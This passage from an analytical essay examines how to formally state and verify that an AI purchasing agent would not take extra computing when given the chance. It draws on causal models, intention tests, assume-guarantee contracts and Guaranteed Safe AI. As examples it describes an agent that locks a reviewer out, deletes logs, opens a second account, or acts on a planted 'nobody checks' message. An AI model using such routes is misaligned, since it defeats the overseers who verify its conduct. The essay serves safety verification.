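Composition allows a condition to be added to the if-part of a claim, without changing whether the claim is true, when the condition would hold under the original if-part anyway. On a day when the agent would not notice a key but would use one if it did, "If there were a key, it would not raise the limit" is true, but "if there were a key and it noticed, it would not raise the limit" is false, as with Stalnaker's match. If the agent would notice the key, composition guarantees that the two claims are either both true or both false.

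Acyclic models therefore behave much like the closest-world theory. Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, showed that they correspond exactly to a subclass of the possible-worlds structures. Galles and Pearl had claimed something similar, but their argument set aside axioms about "or" as irrelevant. Halpern showed that proving a formula may require one of these axioms even when its if-part contains no "or". The correspondence fails for some models with feedback, even when their equations always have a single solution.

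The purchasing agent and its reviewer form a feedback loop if the reviewer checks more often when spending rises and the agent spends less when checks are frequent. The equations for such a loop may have several solutions or none. The usual remedy, which Halpern describes, is to index the variables by time, so that today's checking depends on yesterday's spending and the loop disappears. Modeling agents who anticipate one another's choices requires additional formal tools.

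### From what the agent does to what it is after

"Seize" suggests an aim as well as an effect. To analyse aims, causal modellers first ask what an action caused. Suppose the agent raises the limit just before a colleague would have done the same. The company would have overspent even if the agent had held back, so by a simple "but for" test the agent made no difference. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause avoids this result by letting the modeller hold some facts at their actual values. In the standard example, which Halpern and Pass retell, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. But if the modeller holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit it, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause. Likewise, holding fixed the fact that the colleague never changed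 the limit makes the agent a cause of the overspending.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) extend causal models from causes to aims in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, someone who takes an action intends an outcome if they would not have taken the action had it made no difference to that outcome. To work out what the agent would have done, they give the agent a probability distribution over causal models and a utility function, which scores how much the agent likes each result, and assume that it maximizes expected utility.

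Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine the idea. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make that action just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would no longer want the fire, so he intends to get the money. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

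In the full definition, the agent follows a policy π in a causal model that represents its own beliefs, and could have followed some other policy π̂ from a reference set. It intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome belongs to a set Y for which

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y as π would make it]

Here U is the agent's total utility, and the right-hand side is the utility π̂ would get if the variables in Y still took the values that π gives them. The definition fixes those values only in the circumstances where the agent meant to bring them about. It also excludes side effects by requiring that no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances meet the condition. It uses sets of outcomes to cover cases like that of Alice, who gives to charity for three reasons and wouldn't give for any one of them alone.

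An invented example applies this definition to the purchasing agent. Suppose the agent values finishing a computing job at 10 and subtracts 1 for the trouble of raising the limit. The job needs extra computing, and the reviewer is away. Raising the limit scores 9 and leaving it alone scores 0. If the extra computing were guaranteed, leaving the limit alone would score 10, so the agent intends to get the computing, though only as a means. If only the company's larger bill were guaranteed, leaving the limit alone would still score 0, so the bill is a side effect. The definition therefore covers an agent that takes resources in pursuit of a harmless goal, a case that worries many safety researchers. It does not cover an agent that runs up a huge bill without caring about it, which an official would presumably also want to rule out.

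Ward and colleagues also correct a fault in the earlier definition of intending a particular outcome, which required the outcome to be the best possible one for the agent. In their example, a video recommender scores well when people keep watching, and highest when a viewer falls asleep with the app on. The recommender can't put anyone to sleep, yet under the earlier definition it intends for viewers to fall asleep and doesn't intend to keep them watching.

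Nobody can directly observe a model's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural test, which guarantees the outcome and checks whether the behaviour changes. They prove that the test agrees with the definition for an agent that behaves optimally under every intervention and changes course only for a strictly better result. They tried it on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user reported a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to get emergency help. After the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get help to the user.

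Another trial was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". A naive reading of the test is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognized the instructions until the user named them, or that the new sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In either case, the added sentence gave GPT-4 new information besides guaranteeing an outcome. A tester who tells the purchasing agent that its extra computing has already arrived faces the same difficulty, because the message may also reveal that somebody is watching.

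### Whether there is an agent to ask about

An aim must belong to an agent, which *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses left or right, goes the way it chose with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of this, it starts choosing left. To represent this, they pair each ordinary variable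 with a "mechanism" variable that sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. An arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule shows that the mouse adapts.

For the purchasing agent, the experiment would be to change the provider's software so that a higher limit brings no extra computing, and to make sure the agent has this information. If the agent then stops raising the limit, it was raising it to get more computing. If it continues, the behaviour is more like a habit, though it may still be expensive.

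By this definition, a trained policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, because it won't adapt after training. The training process that produced it is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues similarly count a thermostat as an agent only together with its designers. It is odd for software that spends a company's money not to count as an agent. Ward and colleagues argue, however, that language models can adapt to changes described in a prompt without retraining, and so can reasonably count as agents.

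The definition also shows that "if given the chance" is ambiguous. A key might turn up once, unannounced, after the weights are fixed, which modellers call a post-policy intervention. Or keys might lie around throughout training, so that the policy develops in their presence, which they call a pre-policy intervention. The 0.01 above is for the post-policy case. An agent that had trained among unguarded keys could have a very different U_A.

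Compagno and Zennaro reject adding intentions or decisions to a causal model as further variables. They argue that this turns an agent into one more mechanism, and that a link from the desired effect back to the action creates a loop. They would leave the original model unchanged and treat the agent as something that intervenes on it in response to what would have happened otherwise. For example, someone turns on a heater because the room would have stayed cold. This approach keeps the description of the company separate from the description of the agent, which is useful when an agent moves between companies. But the basic version assumes that the agent knows the true causal structure of the system it acts on, and an AI agent in an unfamiliar cloud account may not.

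### Chances that no variable names

So far the claim has been about one key in one folder, but "if given the chance" seems to cover any chance at all. A causal model cannot express that. In Halpern's language, formulas mention only variables in a fixed signature, normally a finite one. A modeller can write "if C, then not A" and add similar claims for an unlocked account or a colleague's offer to look away, but these cover only the chances the modeller has listed. Even 20 opportunities, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations.

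If a causal model has no variable for a situation, the effect of that situation is included in the unobserved factors. Suppose the agent always uses a key it has noticed if it has also read a message saying that nobody checks the account. The message arrives on 1% of days, and on other days the agent uses about 1% of the keys it notices. Together these make up the 0.02 for U_A. If someone learns of the weakness and sends the message every day, the probability that the agent raises the limit when a key is in reach goes from 0.01 to 0.5. Nobody could have predicted this change from the five equations alone.

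Modellers reply by giving the message a variable, M. The model can then include P(A | do(C = 1, M = 1)) = 0.5, and anyone who reads it can see the problem. Halpern also proved that, in acyclic models, whether a formula is valid depends only on the variables it mentions. A formula about 3 variables out of 100 can therefore be checked without the other 97, and adding variables later doesn't require anyone to withdraw earlier inferences. The proof doesn't settle which variables to add, however. An accurate version of the claim would say "given any of these chances" and list them.

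### Claims with "or" in them

Opportunities can be hard to combine in a causal model even when each has a variable. "If a key were in reach or a colleague offered to look away, the agent would not raise the limit" is ordinary English, but do() has to set particular variables to particular values, and "or" leaves open which ones. Halpern agrees with Galles and Pearl that such sentences have no obvious meaning in causal models. They do have a meaning on Lewis's theory, where this one is true if the agent does not raise the limit in the closest worlds where a key is in reach or a colleague offers to look away.

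Several people have tried to fill the gap. For "if A or B, then C" to be true, the philosopher Briggs requires C to hold if A is true, if B is true, and if both are. Halpern and Pass object that Briggs doesn't justify this rule, which lets one infer "if A, then C" from "if A or B, then C", an inference that most authors reject. In *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents* (2023), Rosella and Sprenger take a weighted average over the models in which "A or B" comes true. In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* (2017), Pearl uses "imaging", which shifts probability among possible worlds. In *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models*, Günther extends the models to allow causes with "or" in them. Halpern and Pearl had left these out because, they argued, none remain "once all the relevant facts are known".

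The choice makes a practical difference. Suppose the agent raises the limit with probability 0.01 if a key is in reach and 0.2 if a colleague offers to look away. With equal weights, the average is 0.105. If keys get nine times the weight of offers, it is 0.029, and a developer could advertise a risk below 5%. On Lewis's theory, if stray keys are closer to actuality than corrupt colleagues, only the keys count, and the developer could advertise a risk of 0.01. Briggs's rule may be wrong about English, but it suits a safety assurance because it doesn't let a common, harmless case hide a rare, bad one. A developer can get the same protection without settling the dispute by making a separate claim about each case and each combination.

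Halpern and Pass suggest a more general solution. They restate the definition of actual cause so that it works in any framework that already has counterfactuals, including Stalnaker's and Lewis's, and prove that it agrees with the original on causal models. This allows "or", nested counterfactuals, backtracking, and claims about beliefs, such as what Alice would do if someone made her believe that a vaccine worked. Using this approach for the official's sentence gives a richer language, but may again require judging which possible worlds are closest to the actual one.

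### What counts as a resource

R is true when the agent ends the day with more computing power than it is allowed. R is therefore false for an agent that stays within the limit but copies customers' passwords. If the modeller instead counts anything useful as a resource, R is true every time the agent does its job.

Kenton and colleagues state that each variable in a causal model needs a specified procedure for measuring it and for setting it. "Resources" has neither procedure. Even "more computing" can be set in several ways. The provider might give away free hours, or a manager might raise the limit, and the effects on the bill would differ. Modellers respond by splitting "resources" into computing, money, passwords and so on, each with its own test, and making a claim about each. This turns a vague disagreement into a definite one about what is on the list, but two companies could still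 draw up different lists, and both models could be accurate.

Matching real events to interventions takes judgement too. An engineer who drops a key into a folder has performed do(C = 1). If the folder was open on the agent's screen, the engineer may also have performed do(N = 1), which increases the chance of a raised limit from 0.01 to 0.02. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* discusses rules for deciding which interventions an action counts as. It compares one rule, based on the action's complexity, to Lewis's closest worlds.

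The list of actions in a causal model matters as much as the list of outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider someone who acts with a gun to his head. By their definition, he intended what he did if the model includes refusal as an option, but not if the model gives him no alternative.

### Alternatives out of reach

An intervention can set a variable to a value that nobody could have brought about. *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield) describes an automated system that sounds an alarm but leaves a human too little time to abort. In the model, do(H = 1) makes the human abort and prevents the accident, which could suggest that the human could have prevented it. The human is then blamed for not doing something they couldn't do, when the problem was the automation's speed or the warning's design. In the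 purchasing example, do(H = 1) makes the reviewer reverse the change even on a day when the reviewer has no access to the account.

Proponents of this view reply by keeping the causal model and restricting which interventions count as alternatives for a given agent. Each agent controls certain variables. Each action requires some amount of time, money or authority, and has a "gate" that is open or shut depending on the circumstances, including what the agent can observe. An alternative is feasible only if the agent could reach it through a sequence of permitted actions. When actions require none of these resources and every gate is open, the agent can make any ordinary intervention on the variables it controls.

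This can give "the chance" a definite meaning, although Chakraborty and colleagues mainly address responsibility and advice to people a system has turned down. The agent has a chance to take extra computing if some sequence of actions open to it ends with R true. An expired key or a key in a folder it can't read gives it no chance, but two partial permissions might together give it one. In their example of a group, a pause switch needs approvals from several people. No signer can stop a loss alone, but a large enough group can if the time window is still open. An agent and a careless colleague might likewise do together what neither could do alone, though what the colleague would actually do is a separate question.

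Finding such chances can be hard. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that deciding whether a feasible sequence of at most k actions exists is NP-complete. A proposed sequence is quick to check, but searching for one is as hard as a large class of notoriously difficult problems. The answer can also be wrong if the gates don't match the real system. If expired keys fail in the model but the provider's software still accepts them, the calculation will find no chance on a day when the agent has one.

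## The view that assume–guarantee contracts can state the claim

A causal model of the purchasing agent's day must include an equation for the reviewer, although the agent's developer doesn't control the reviewer. Engineers who build one part of a car have a similar problem, and they often write down what they need from everything else. An assume–guarantee contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about how the component behaves if that assumption holds. For the purchasing agent, the environment is the company, the cloud provider and anyone else who can reach the account.

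*Contract-based Design* (Phan-Minh, 2021) traces the idea of contracts to Tony Hoare's 1969 logic, which pairs a program with a condition that holds before it runs and another that holds afterwards. Bertrand Meyer later coined "design by contract" for software, and engineers have since extended the method to aircraft power systems and traffic control.

### Sets of behaviours

In Phan-Minh's version, a behaviour is an endless sequence of snapshots, each recording which of a fixed list of yes-or-no variables are true at that moment. One behaviour of the purchasing agent and its surroundings might begin with no key on Monday, a key on Tuesday and a raised limit on Wednesday. A contract (A, G) is a pair of sets of behaviours, where A contains those that the assumption allows and G contains those that the guarantee allows. A component M is the set of behaviours that the component permits. (These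 letters are standard in the field and are unrelated to the causal model's A and M.) Connecting two components gives the set of behaviours that both permit.

M satisfies the contract when

A ∩ M ⊆ G

Every behaviour in both A and M is in G. Equivalently, every behaviour in M is outside A or in G.

A contract can hold the purchasing agent to a guarantee about an outcome, such as the company's computing bill, even though the agent only reads text and issues commands. But the contract's assumption then has to contain a world model. Westman and Nyberg (2017), in *Conditions of contracts for separating responsibilities in heterogeneous systems*, argue that safety guarantees have to refer to the environment, because a component is risky only through its effects there. They point out that the car-safety standard ISO 26262 defines hazards by what people can observe at the level of the whole vehicle.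 They also describe a model for software in which the assumption has three parts: how sensors turn the state of the world into inputs, how outputs turn into effects, and how the rest of the world behaves. For the purchasing agent, these are how a key in a folder shows up as text, what the provider's software does with a command, and what the reviewer does.

### Parts that engineers can check alone

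A new contract refines an old one if it has a weaker assumption and a stronger guarantee. More exactly, every environment that suits the old contract also suits the new one, and every component that satisfies the new contract also satisfies the old one. A developer can therefore replace an agent with one built to a refined contract without asking the customer to change anything.

Composing two contracts gives a contract for the two connected components. Any two components that satisfy their own contracts must together satisfy the composed one, and each, combined with the outside environment, must meet the other's assumption. If two teams refine their contracts separately, the composition of the new contracts refines the composition of the old ones. Engineers value contracts mainly because each team can check its component alone and the results combine. In Westman and Nyberg's main scenario,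 a client outsources a component to a supplier, and the two need to share only the contract and a list of the component's connections.

Suppose the cloud provider guarantees that it will log every change to the spending limit. The reviewer assumes that this log exists and guarantees that it will review each change within a day. The agent's developer can then assume that the reviewer will check each change within a day, without knowing how the reviewer works.

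But at least one party has to give a guarantee that doesn't depend on the other's, as the provider does above. Suppose the agent's contract is to leave the log intact if someone reviews it, and the reviewer's is to review changes if the log is intact. If the agent deletes the log and the reviewer does nothing, both have satisfied their contracts, because each one's assumption was false.

### Two contracts for the purchasing agent

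Two contracts might both appear under the heading "does not take more computing than allowed". Their guarantee is the same: the agent never ends a day with more computing than managers allow. Both assume that nobody else raises the limit without permission. They differ in the rest of the assumption:

- The no-exposure contract assumes that no manager's key is ever within the agent's reach.
- The review contract allows keys to turn up at any time, and assumes that a reviewer looks at every change to the limit within a day and reverses any that no manager approved.

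An agent that would use every key it found can satisfy the no-exposure contract, because the assumption excludes every behaviour in which it finds one. A developer could therefore prove that the agent satisfies the contract without showing what the agent would do if it found a key.

The review contract is more demanding. A change made at four in the afternoon may stand until four the next day, so an agent that raises the limit and immediately spends the extra breaks the contract. An agent satisfies the contract if it leaves the limit alone, or if it raises the limit but waits for the review before spending. The contract therefore constrains the outcome but doesn't forbid raising the limit. An official who also cares about that action could add a guarantee that the agent never issues a command to raise the limit.

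Neither contract refines the other, since one allows exposed keys and the other allows absent reviewers. A cautious customer could ask for both, and Phan-Minh shows that the combined assumption allows whatever either assumption allows. It still doesn't allow a week in which a key turns up while the reviewer is on holiday, which is probably what most people mean by "the chance". A stronger assumption makes a contract easier to satisfy, so a developer has a reason to strengthen it. A reader should therefore check whether the assumption allows the worrying situation before looking at the guarantee.

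### No closest world to choose

A contract covers every behaviour that its assumption allows, however remote, whereas Lewis considers only the closest worlds. If the assumption allows both cases, the contract applies whether a careless engineer mislaid the key or the security team planted it.

A contract, unlike a counterfactual, still holds when conditions are added to its assumption. If A′ is a smaller set of behaviours inside A, then A′ ∩ M is inside A ∩ M, and so inside G. One example is the agent that raises the limit only after reading that nobody checks the account. The review contract's assumption restricts what the reviewer does but not the messages, so if the agent overspends after a false message, it has broken the contract. If the message is true, nobody is checking, so the assumption fails and the contract no longer applies.

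In this respect contracts resemble counterfactuals on Warmbrōd's account, except that engineers write down the range of worlds, so a later remark can't change it.

A contract can still be informative about situations that never occur. If A allows exposed keys, an agent that satisfies the contract would meet the guarantee if a key appeared, even if none ever does. But showing that an agent satisfies the contract requires knowing which behaviours M contains. For a small controller, an engineer can often work this out from the code. A language model that samples its words at random gives at least a tiny probability to almost any output, so M contains nearly everything, including the limit-raising command. The claim that the model satisfies a plain contract about its outputs will then usually be false, for the same reason that a one-in-a-million chance can make "would not" false. Engineers can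 add a filter that makes the command impossible, or put probabilities into the contract.

### When the assumption fails

A behaviour outside A can't break the contract, whatever the component does. Phan-Minh gives the example of a parking garage with robot valets, whose contract assumes that each valet works at a certain speed. If one car has a flat tyre, the assumption about its valet fails, and the other valets may then abandon their work without breaking the contract. Since a behaviour is a whole history, this also applies to what the component did before the assumption failed. If the reviewer misses a change on Friday, overspending on the previous Monday doesn't break the review contract.

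This is more serious when the component can make its own assumption false. As Phan-Minh notes, a system that stops its environment from meeting the assumption counts as satisfying the contract. So an agent satisfies the review contract if it locks the reviewer out of the account and then buys as much computing as it likes. Adding "and does not interfere with the reviewer" to the guarantee doesn't help, because the lockout makes the assumption false and the whole guarantee then no longer applies. The ban on interference needs its own contract, with an assumption that the agent can't affect.

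A component also satisfies a contract trivially when it has no behaviour in common with the assumption, so a component with no behaviours satisfies every contract. A common remedy is to divide a component's connections into inputs and outputs and require it to accept any input at any time. A developer then can't describe an agent as one that never encounters a key. This doesn't work for many physical parts, whose models don't separate inputs from outputs. For those, Westman and Nyberg add two conditions. The supplier's component must permit every behaviour in both A and G, and the client's environment must permit at least one behaviour in G. Together with the usual conditions, these ensure that the combined system has some behaviour and that all of its behaviour meets the guarantee.

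### Contracts that react

In *Contracts of Reactivity*, Phan-Minh and Murray propose handling the flat tyre case by specifying in advance how the system must respond when an assumption fails. Their reactive contract has four parts: a set of assumptions, a set of guarantees, a list of the sequences in which assumptions may replace one another, and a list of reactions that pair each assumption in a sequence with a guarantee. The system must meet the guarantee paired with the current assumption, and must switch to the next guarantee as soon as another assumption takes over.

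To switch, the system has to know which assumption now holds. Phan-Minh therefore requires that no two assumptions allow the same first snapshot, and proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for every behaviour to fit at most one sequence of assumptions.

The thesis includes a simulation of two robots that move a crate among three islands. One bridge may go out of service, and so may the buttons that operate a second bridge. The program checked whether the robots could guarantee each of 7 goals from each of 72 starting situations, which took about 40 minutes on a laptop. When a certain button might fail, the resulting strategy kept the robots from being on the home island together, even while the button still worked, because its failure would have stranded them there.

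A reactive contract for the purchasing agent could require it to stay within its computing allowance while reviews continue and to make no changes to the account once they lapse. That would cover the reviewer's holiday but not a failure that nobody listed, because the contract is again trivially satisfied when events follow an unlisted sequence. The agent would also have to find out that reviews had lapsed, which is information an agent inclined to misuse a key would want. It may be safer to have the provider's software freeze the limit whenever the reviewer has been absent for a day.

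### Three layers of checks

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply contracts to agents built on language models. Theirs is a position paper without experiments. In their example, a carer asks a robot to visit three rooms in a care home before 15:00, bring water if needed and not disturb residents during rest periods. The robot's plan goes through three layers:

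- The user layer checks the plan against the request, the home's policies and ethical rules before the robot observes anything. It would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
- The operational layer uses sensor data to check whether the robot's certification covers the present situation. It blocks a visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer controls movement from moment to moment, for example by limiting the force of the robot's arm.

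Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. Bensalem and colleagues argue that a design with fewer than three stages must either leave something unchecked or rebuild the missing stages internally, because the information arrives at three different times. They are surely right that no check before the start can settle facts that don't exist yet. The number three seems to come more from robotics, since a purchasing agent has no arm to control, but the timing matters for that agent too. A plan to buy computing would pass the user layer at nine in the morning, before the agent has opened the folder with the key. The later layers can send a plan back when they detect a violation, but they would first have to recognize that using the key is a violation.

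Each guarantee holds only with some probability. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers, the probability that all three hold is at least

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

however the failures are related. A sharper figure requires conditional probabilities. If the operational guarantee holds in 94% of the cases where the user layer's does, and the functional guarantee in 96% of the cases where both others do, the result is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.857. One weak layer does lasting damage: if the operational layer's 0.90 falls to 0.75, the lower bound drops to 0.62, and raising both other layers to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

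Nobody yet knows how to estimate these probabilities well. Each step of an agent's work depends on the earlier steps, so statistics for independent samples don't apply. A fault in a model that several layers share could also disable them all at once, and the probabilities have to be estimated again whenever the model is updated. Bensalem and colleagues also want guarantees to weaken gradually when an assumption is slightly false, but this requires a measure of how much two plans differ in meaning, which doesn't exist for language models. Their architecture covers a single agent and doesn't check messages from other agents, which might give it false beliefs.

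Adding probabilities also gives up the main advantage contracts have over counterfactuals, which is that a guarantee still holds when a condition is added. As in the causal model, an average can hide a rare message that reliably makes the agent misbehave, so a guarantee that holds on 99% of days may fail once we add the condition that the message arrives.

### Rules, monitoring and reminders

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a contract for whole sessions with an agent and tests it on real models. The contract lists preconditions for the start of the session, hard constraints that the agent must never break, soft constraints that it may break briefly, and recovery steps. An agent satisfies the contract to the degree (p, δ, k) if, whenever the preconditions hold, it meets two conditions, each with probability at least p. The first is that it keeps every hard constraint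 at every step. The second is that whenever the share of soft constraints it keeps falls below 1 − δ, the share recovers within k steps. Since the preconditions concern only the start, the contract still applies if a key turns up halfway through the session.

Bhardwaj shows why recovery matters with an agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99. If the steps are independent, the probability that it completes 100 steps without a lapse is only about 0.37. If recovery repairs 95% of lapses, the probability that every lapse is repaired is at least 0.95. Recovery helps when the lapse is an unprofessional tone, but it helps less when money has already been spent. Spending limits are hard constraints in this scheme, so the relevant figure for them would be 0.37.

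The tests covered 1,980 sessions. In the main experiment, seven models from six companies acted as financial advisers in 420 conversations of six turns each. In half of these, the model's prompt included the contract's rules, and a monitoring program prompted the model again, at most once per turn, if it broke a soft constraint. In the other half, the model got neither the rules nor the follow-up prompts. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each reply met 12 constraints.

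On average, models kept 97.3% of the hard constraints with the contract and 96.1% without it. The improvement was statistically significant for only two models, Mistral Large 3 and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 still averaged 1.93 hard violations per session with the contract, against 2.07 without. Bhardwaj defines a single hard violation as a breach, so keeping most constraints on average doesn't imply a high p.

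The soft constraints gave a stranger result, with 6.15 violations per session under the contract and 0.10 without it. Bhardwaj calls this a "transparency effect", in which contracts reveal violations that would otherwise be missed. But Bhardwaj also says the same evaluator checked both sets of conversations against the same constraints. If so, better visibility can't explain the difference, and either the rules changed how the models replied or something affected the scoring. Under the contract, every model had close to one violation per turn, which would fit a single rule that failed almost every time.

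A further experiment introduced an adversarial message on the third turn. The four models tested still kept at least 91% of hard constraints afterwards, and 100% in 6 of the 12 combinations of model and attack. The monitor caught every violation in a separate benchmark of 200 scenarios, but that benchmark used invented records of agents' actions, so the result shows that the monitor applies its rules correctly and isn't evidence of how agents behave.

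Parts that work alone can fail when combined. In one incident, the cloud platform's default content filter blocked 40–60% of legitimate conversations, apparently because the contract's rules contained words such as "prohibited". Bhardwaj had to switch to a less restrictive filter.

### Conduct and tendencies

Bensalem and colleagues treat the language model as a fixed black box, and their guarantees apply to the model and its three layers together. These guarantees enforce conduct while the agent runs, but they do not establish what the model would do without them.

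Bhardwaj's scheme mixes the two. The soft guarantee depends on the reminders, so it concerns conduct under enforcement. In the experiments the monitor recorded hard violations without trying to correct them, so the hard-constraint figures come closer to measuring a tendency. The figures with the contract measure the models' tendency to follow rules in the prompt, while those without it measure what the models do when they haven't been given the rules. Both sets of figures come from conversations about matters such as retirement planning and tax, which are very different from the case of a manager's key in an unguarded folder.

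The same formula, A ∩ M ⊆ G, can express either kind of guarantee, depending on what M includes. If M is the agent with its filter, the developer can satisfy the contract by improving the filter without changing the model. If M is the agent alone, the contract describes something like a disposition, limited to the circumstances that A allows. A company that has bought the first kind of guarantee can still learn something about the second by logging the commands the filter blocks. If the log shows that the filter stops a limit-raising command every week, the company has good reason not to run the model without the filter.

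## The view that safety needs an explicit model of the world

A filter that blocks every command to raise a spending limit can work without a description of the company. But some increases are legitimate, so a company may want a check that blocks only the commands that would leave it with more computing power than managers allow. Such a check has to predict what the provider's software and everyone else would do next. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that strong assurances about powerful AI systems require predictions of this kind, and that people should be able to inspect the model used to make them. They call their family of approaches Guaranteed Safe AI.

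Proponents of this view compare relying on testing alone to building bridges without much theory. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood structures better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

### World model, specification and verifier

The approach has three components. In the formal definition, the world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the agent's next observation. The safety specification φ takes a policy π and a world model, and gives a number φ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the company ends the day over its limit. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and may return a range. The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls in a permitted set, such as all values below one in ten thousand.

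The world model has to cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. The specification has to express how much risk society accepts, and Dalrymple and colleagues think people should ideally decide that level by collective deliberation. The specification also has to be accurate, because an AI system that optimizes hard may satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. If the purchasing agent's specification forbids only changes to the spending limit, the agent could open a second account.

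Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above. At level 8, testers know how much of the range of possible situations they haven't covered. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper bound that is never lower than the probability of failure under the world model. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one, so an untrusted AI system can do the searching.

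In one of their examples, which is similar to the purchasing agent, an AI system allocates a data centre's computing power among customers. The specification covers business agreements, legal limits on computing and attempted break-ins. The world model describes how the centre separates its customers, allocates resources and secures its hardware.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked:

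- Level 0: there is no world model. The training data and the system's design contain assumptions about the world, but nobody has written them down.
- Level 1: the world model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read.
- Level 2: machine learning produces a generator of probabilistic causal models. People test whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made, such as those in the scientific literature.
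- Level 3: human experts have fully audited one or more probabilistic causal models, which machine learning may have helped to write.
- Level 4: someone has formally verified that the world model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: there is again no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

Suppose the purchasing agent trained only in companies where a reviewer was always on duty. At level 0, it might act as if someone reviews every change, and no document would show this. A level 1 simulator might predict ordinary days well, but that isn't enough. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains that learned models often leave out operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and causal dependencies. A model may learn that poor visibility goes with collisions without representing what would happen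 if visibility got worse. Zou is writing about the models inside AI systems, but a checker's simulator can have the same fault, for example if its training records come from the company where keys appear only as traps.

The five equations for the purchasing agent would reach level 3 once experts had audited them. An auditor can read "H = A and U_H" and ask what happens when the reviewer is on holiday. Level 4 would take an enormous amount of computation for anything as complicated as a company. Level 5 suits action claims, since "the agent never issues a limit-raising command" needs no description of the provider or the reviewer. It rarely suits outcome claims, because in some possible world the provider raises the limit by mistake.

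A single system can combine rigorous models of its sensors with weaker models of its social surroundings. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers. For messier settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a program that people can read. They also suggest learning a probability distribution over many theories, because a system that learns only one theory is prone to being confidently wrong in new situations.

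### Allowing more than can happen

A world model can be useful without being exact. A sound over-approximation allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps more, so a plan that is safe in every course of events the model allows is also safe in reality.

Suppose the purchasing agent has 21 hours of computing left for the day, and each job takes 4 hours or occasionally 5. The world model allows any duration from 3 to 5 hours. A plan to run four jobs passes, because they can't use more than 20 hours. A plan to run five fails, because the model allows them to use 25, although on most days they would use 20. So the company gives up work it could usually have done within its allowance. If a job could really take 6 hours, the model would be unsound, and four jobs could use 24 hours even though the proof had no errors. A model that allows any duration is sound, but no plan to run a job would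 pass.

This model gives a set of allowed durations without probabilities. A modeller who knows more might add that each job has a 1% chance of taking 5 hours and otherwise takes 4. Five jobs then exceed the allowance only if at least two are slow. If the jobs are independent, the probability is about 0.001. If an overloaded provider makes all of them slow on the same days, it is 0.01. A modeller who doesn't know how the jobs are related can keep the 1% and allow every possible relation between them. The probability is then at most 0.025, which occurs if slow jobs always come in pairs.

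That is why the formal world model returns a set of probability distributions over possible outcomes. It doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions themselves, so the verifier has to check that the specification holds under every one of them. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, and Dalrymple and colleagues would use it for parts of the world that are too complex to predict, including people.

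### Harm compared with doing nothing

A specification can itself be a counterfactual. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, gives an example that can be written as

P( for some person v: Harmed(v) if the AI acts, and not Harmed(v) if it does nothing ) < 10⁻⁴

The checker runs the world model twice with the same unknown factors, once with the AI controller and once with a controller that does nothing. This resembles the twin model that causal modellers use. Harm to a person counts against the AI if that person would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. Because the checker compares outcomes for each person, rescuing ten people doesn't offset injuring an eleventh.

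For the purchasing agent, we can count ending the day over the limit as harm. In the five-equation model, an agent that does nothing never goes over. The actual agent goes over with probability 0.001 when a key is in reach, so it fails. But if a key is in reach on only one day in twenty, the probability averaged over all days is 0.00005, and the agent passes. Dalrymple would prefer a bound that holds separately for every plausible starting condition. If "a key is in the folder" is one of those conditions, the agent must meet the bound on days with a key, without averaging in the days that have none.

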